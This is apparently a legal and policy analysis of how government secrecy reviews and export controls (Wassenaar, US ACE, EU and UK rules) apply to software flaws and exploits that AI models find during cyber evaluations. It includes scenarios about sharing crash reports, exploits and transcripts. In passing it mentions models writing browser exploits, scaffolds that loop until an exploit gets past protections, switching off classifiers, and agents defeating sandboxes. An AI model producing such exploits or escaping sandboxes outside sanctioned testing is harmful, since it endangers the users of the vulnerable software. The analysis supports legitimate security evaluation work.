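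The case for secrecy is especially weak when a commercial model found the flaw. The government knows the model can find it, and the developer may be about to sell access to thousands of customers, some of whom will use it to test the same software. Rediscovery isn't certain, because the developer's filters may block some attackers and the testers may have used more computing power or expert help than most customers have. But a spy agency would depend on those obstacles for as long as it wanted to use the flaw.

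Intelligence agencies can reasonably reply that they need to keep some flaws secret. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery could leave them with fewer usable flaws. Each remaining flaw would then be harder to replace. An agency tracking a terrorist cell may need access for only two weeks, so the chance that someone else finds the flaw within a year matters much less. Disclosing the flaw also wouldn't stop China's agencies from keeping the flaws they know about, including those that vendors must report to the ministry there.

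Still, a short operation justifies only a short delay in disclosure. The annual reviews in both countries made more sense when a flaw might stay secret for years. An agency could instead set a date when each flaw's secrecy expires and run every new leading model against the affected software. It would have to disclose the flaw if a model found it. Otherwise it could keep the flaw secret a little longer, though the next model might find it.

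Some flaws would be too dangerous to keep secret even briefly. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said Britain's process would almost certainly have led to disclosure of a flaw like the one behind WannaCry, because an attack using it could spread from machine to machine on its own.

### What developers might hold back

If a developer thinks a testing body might keep the zero-days its model finds secret, it has reasons to share less. The developer and its customers may run the vulnerable software. If the flaw later caused damage, the developer would have to explain why it had helped a government find it and hadn't warned anyone. It could respond by limiting access to transcripts, removing certain targets from the test, or declining a voluntary test. The testing body would then learn less about the model.

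In 2020, CISA ordered US civilian agencies to publish policies for outsiders who report flaws in the agencies' own systems, and barred the agencies from submitting those reports to the equities process. Researchers could then report a flaw without worrying that the government would keep it secret for offensive use. CAISI and AISI could likewise promise in their testing agreements to keep flaws out of the equities process and to tell the vendor within a fixed number of days. For CAISI, the White House would probably have to approve an exception to the charter. The developer should keep its own right to report the flaw in case the testing body breaks its promise.

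Intelligence officials could object that this hands the decision to a company. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an attempt to build a private-sector equities process. The piece is an interview with two former US officials, one of whom advises Anthropic. Voters and legislatures had no say in which organizations Anthropic chose for the project. A promise to tell the vendor within a fixed period would reduce the discretion of both the company and the government.

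## Do export controls limit the sharing of AI-generated exploits?

Export controls normally let a tester tell a foreign vendor about a flaw without a license. The tester may need a license to send the method behind a working exploit, or a tool built to produce exploits, to someone who isn't helping to fix the flaw. Sending an email or sharing a folder can count as an export, and in the United States so can showing a file to a foreign colleague. Good intentions protect a tester less than they do under the hacking laws, because US authorities can impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew it needed a license.

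### What the Wassenaar list covers

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Members include the United States, Britain, Australia, Russia and most EU countries, but not China. Each member applies the lists through its own laws. At least 22 other states use the Wassenaar list or the EU's version of it (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026, *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*).

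In 2013, the members added entries on "intrusion software". The term covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective measures, such as the sandbox that isolates a browser from the rest of a computer. The software must also extract or change data, or make a program run an outsider's instructions. An exploit that takes over a fully protected browser fits this definition, but a stolen password doesn't because it isn't software. The two Firefox exploits that Claude wrote may not fit it, since they worked only with some of the browser's protections missing.

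The list does not control intrusion software itself. It controls the means of making and using it.

| Entry | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4A005 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software | A server built to run spyware |
| 4D004 | Software specially designed or modified for the same purposes | A program that builds and delivers exploits |
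| 4E001.c | Technology, meaning technical information, for developing intrusion software | A written method for escaping a browser's sandbox |

The list can therefore cover an explanation of how to write an exploit without covering the finished exploit. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a skilled reader may learn the method from the exploit's source code. Bromley and Brockmann count certain exploits among the items the entries cover, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that any exploit is exempt.

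### Why researchers objected

Researchers routinely explain flaws to colleagues and vendors in other countries, and these explanations can count as technology for developing intrusion software. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) points out that the Wassenaar entries implicitly covered vulnerabilities and exploits that governments hadn't regulated before. In 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because moving exploits across borders was legally difficult.

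The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its own version that year. It received more than 300 comments, many warning that the rule would obstruct legitimate security work, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The United States then renegotiated the text with the other members.

The 2017 changes exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them, to resolve it. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) defines cyber incident response as exchanging necessary information or software about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it.

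Neither exemption covers everyone with a good reason to see a flaw. For example, a researcher who wants to compare two models' exploits isn't covered, because the comparison doesn't resolve the flaw. The exemptions also apply to technology, not to the software in 4D004. An evaluator can therefore explain a flaw to a vendor under an exemption, but needs another legal basis to send the program that generated the exploit.

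### The American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the entries in October 2021 in *Information Security Controls*. It also created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), because the entries would otherwise require a license for exports to every country except Canada. The table gives the main limits from the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, current to August 2026.

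| Recipient | Does ACE apply? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country such as Iran or North Korea | No |
| Government body in a country that BIS lists in Group D, such as China or Saudi Arabia | No, with narrow exceptions for police and incident-response teams in a few countries such as Israel |
| Private organization in China or another country in Groups D:1 or D:5 | Only for vulnerability disclosure, incident response and certain favored recipients, including banks and hospitals |
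| Most recipients elsewhere, including Britain | Yes |

"Government" includes state-run research institutes and anyone acting for them, so a state testing body in a Group D country can't receive exploit-building software under ACE. It can still receive technical information that qualifies as vulnerability disclosure, because the technology entries exclude such disclosure. In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates out of Group D and into a favored group. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that the license exceptions this change makes available require BIS to approve recipients by name. A state laboratory there should therefore check before relying on ACE.

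ACE also doesn't apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to affect a computer without its owner's permission. BIS added the same restriction to its exception for encryption products in May 2022 to close a potential loophole, according to *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022). The export rules define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, which is a lower standard than the intent a hacking charge requires. It could cover a company that sends attack software to an evaluator planning to repeat AISI's July test without changes.

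US export controls generally do not cover published software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. Publishing an exploit can therefore remove the need for an export license, but it also gives the exploit to attackers. A university may be able to use a separate exclusion for fundamental research that it intends to publish, unless it has accepted restrictions on publishing the results. A confidentiality agreement with an AI developer could therefore make the university ineligible for this exclusion.

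The United States also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the country as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. The rule doesn't cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. ACE permits most deemed exports, including those to Chinese employees of a private company, but not those to citizens of embargoed countries or people acting for the government bodies it excludes.

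### The EU and Britain

The EU's dual-use regulation applies the Wassenaar entries directly in every member state, and Britain has the same entries in its own list. Both exempt vulnerability disclosure and incident response from the technology controls, and both exclude information in the public domain. Neither has a general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule, so a laboratory in Paris can usually show an exploit to a Brazilian colleague in the building without exporting it. The laboratory would need to check the rules before emailing the same file to Brazil.

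The EU has a standing authorization that serves much the same purpose as ACE does in the United States. It covers eligible exports to nine destinations, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Australia. Britain has similar open licenses. For other countries, the exporter may have to apply for a license. Bromley and Brockmann note that national authorities interpret the control-list entries differently, so two EU countries could reach different conclusions about the same tool.

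Article 5 of the EU regulation also controls unlisted items designed for covert surveillance of people, when they may be intended for repression or serious violations of human rights. This wouldn't normally cover an exploit written to evaluate a model, but it could cover spyware built from that exploit.

The EU replaced its control list on November 20, 2026. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes no changes concerning intrusion software or AI models. Adding exploit-writing models to the Wassenaar list would be hard because any member can block a new entry. The European Commission has cited reports that Russia blocked controls on other emerging technologies. The EU has started adding some items to its own list without Wassenaar's agreement, and could do the same for these models.

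### Orders and drafts that name AI models

In January 2025, BIS created export controls on the weights of closed AI models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, but not on published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

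In June 2026, the commerce secretary sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The stated concern was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

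On June 26, the department exempted selected organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It withdrew the controls on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The head of BIS later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require one to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

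The order's main legal weakness was that it treated access as an export. A customer who sends a prompt receives an answer, not the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software wasn't an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

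The government could answer that people can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. That is a real security concern, but the rules on source code suggest it isn't enough. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but BIS still leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule.

BIS now seems more willing to regulate remote services. It had earlier advised that providing computing power wasn't an export, but its November rule restricts remote access to advanced chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule doesn't cover access to a model, so an evaluator that lets a foreign partner use a model remotely still has a good argument that it has exported nothing. It should watch for another letter, however.

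In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of certain AI technology for generating malicious code and requiring licenses to export certain AI technology that helps find vulnerabilities, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies, including when they license them for use abroad. The ban would cover code-generating technology that meets set thresholds and is "capable of attacking" critical systems. A developer couldn't easily escape that test by saying it had built the technology for general use.

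### Is an exploit-writing model controlled software?

The Wassenaar entries depend on what software was designed for as well as what it can do. A model falls under 4D004 only if it was specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver intrusion software. A general model such as Claude writes letters, analyzes data and repairs code, and much of what makes it good at programming also makes it good at writing exploits. Its developer can reasonably compare it to a compiler, which hackers use every day even though it wasn't designed for hacking.

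Under US law, software can count as specially designed if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the listed function. The rules exclude some software developed for general purposes, but the developer must prove that purpose with records from the time of development. If the developer rewarded a model in training for producing working exploits, its records would make this harder to prove. The developer could argue that this was a small part of training a general product, but BIS could reply that the entry also covers software "modified" for the listed function.

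A cyber assessment doesn't itself change what the model was designed for. Switching off an outside classifier doesn't either, because the model stays the same. Retraining a model to write exploits better probably counts as modification. Retraining it only to refuse less often is less clear, since the model already had the ability.

The scaffold, meaning the code that connects a model to its tools and directs its work, is more likely to be controlled than the model. Suppose an evaluator writes a scaffold that gives a model a vulnerable program, runs each attempted exploit and asks for another until one gets past the program's protections. That scaffold generates intrusion software, and it may have no other use. Whether the entry covers it depends on what it was designed to do, not on why the evaluator wanted that done, even if the purpose was measurement. A scaffold that also handles ordinary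 programming tasks would be much easier to defend.

It's also unclear whether weights are software. The abandoned 2025 rule listed them as technology, and 4D004 doesn't cover technology. BIS could try to apply 4E001.c instead, but a person can't learn how to develop an exploit by reading weights. The model's answers fit that entry better, because an explanation of how to defeat a browser's protections is the kind of information the entry describes.

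Because published material is excluded, the US, EU and UK list controls generally stop applying to an exploit-writing model once a company posts its weights for anyone to download, even though this increases the danger. Exporting the same model might require a license if the company kept it private. The exclusion protects open research, and no licensing office could recall a file after thousands of people had copied it. But publishing the weights wouldn't exempt a private scaffold that the company sends separately.

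### A British institute sends a crash report to a US vendor

AISI finds that a damaged file crashes an American company's video player, and sends the company the file and a log of the crash. The file and log probably aren't controlled technology, because a crash alone doesn't show anyone how to defeat a protective measure. If AISI adds an explanation of how an attacker could take over the computer, the vulnerability-disclosure exemption applies, since the company is responsible for the fix. The company can rely on the corresponding American exclusion when it sends the report to its foreign engineers so they can fix the flaw.

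AISI should leave out its scaffold. If the scaffold is 4D004 software, the exemption doesn't cover it, and AISI would have to rely on one of Britain's open licenses for the United States and meet its conditions.

### The institute sends a working exploit to a testing partner

Suppose a government laboratory in Singapore wants to check AISI's results, and AISI sends it the finished exploit. The laboratory isn't fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix, and there has been no incident, so neither 2017 exemption applies. AISI would have a better claim to the disclosure exemption if Singapore's response team had agreed to coordinate with the vendor.

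Without an exemption, whether export controls apply depends on what is in the package. The compiled exploit alone may be uncontrolled, because intrusion software isn't itself on the list. Commented source code or a guide to the technique is probably technology under 4E001.c, and a kit for producing variations could fall under 4D004. Britain's main standing authorization doesn't cover Singapore, so AISI would need another open license or an individual one. AISI might argue that the licensing law doesn't bind the Crown, but a contractor sending the files on its behalf couldn't make that argument.

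American law may also apply if the exploit came from a model running in the United States. Nobody has settled whether a model's answer counts as American technology when a British user supplied the prompt. If it does, ACE should allow AISI to send the exploit to Singapore, which isn't in Group D, unless AISI has reason to expect unauthorized use. ACE would not cover sending it to a Chinese state laboratory, and China's disclosure rules would limit what any Chinese laboratory could send back.

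### A developer shares transcripts with its staff

A developer in San Francisco wants four employees to read the transcripts of a cyber assessment. They are citizens of Canada, India, China and Iran, and none is a US permanent resident. Ordinary commands and failed attempts may contain no controlled technology, but a transcript in which the agent explains how it defeated a sandbox probably contains some. If it does, showing it to these employees is a deemed export to all four countries.

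The developer needs no license to share the transcript with the Canadian employee. ACE covers the Indian and Chinese employees, as long as neither is acting for an excluded government body and the developer has no reason to expect misuse. It doesn't cover the Iranian employee, so the developer would need a license or another exception. If the employee's job is to coordinate the fix with the vendor, the developer can argue that the transcript is vulnerability disclosure and therefore outside the technology control, but that argument wouldn't cover an employee who only scores the model.

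Moving the team to London would avoid the deemed-export problem only for technology of purely British origin, because US rules also cover releases of American technology to foreign nationals abroad. In practice, the developer would have difficulty sorting thousands of transcripts to find the ones that contain a method worth controlling. It could give the whole team copies with the exploit details removed and check nationality only for those who need the full transcripts.
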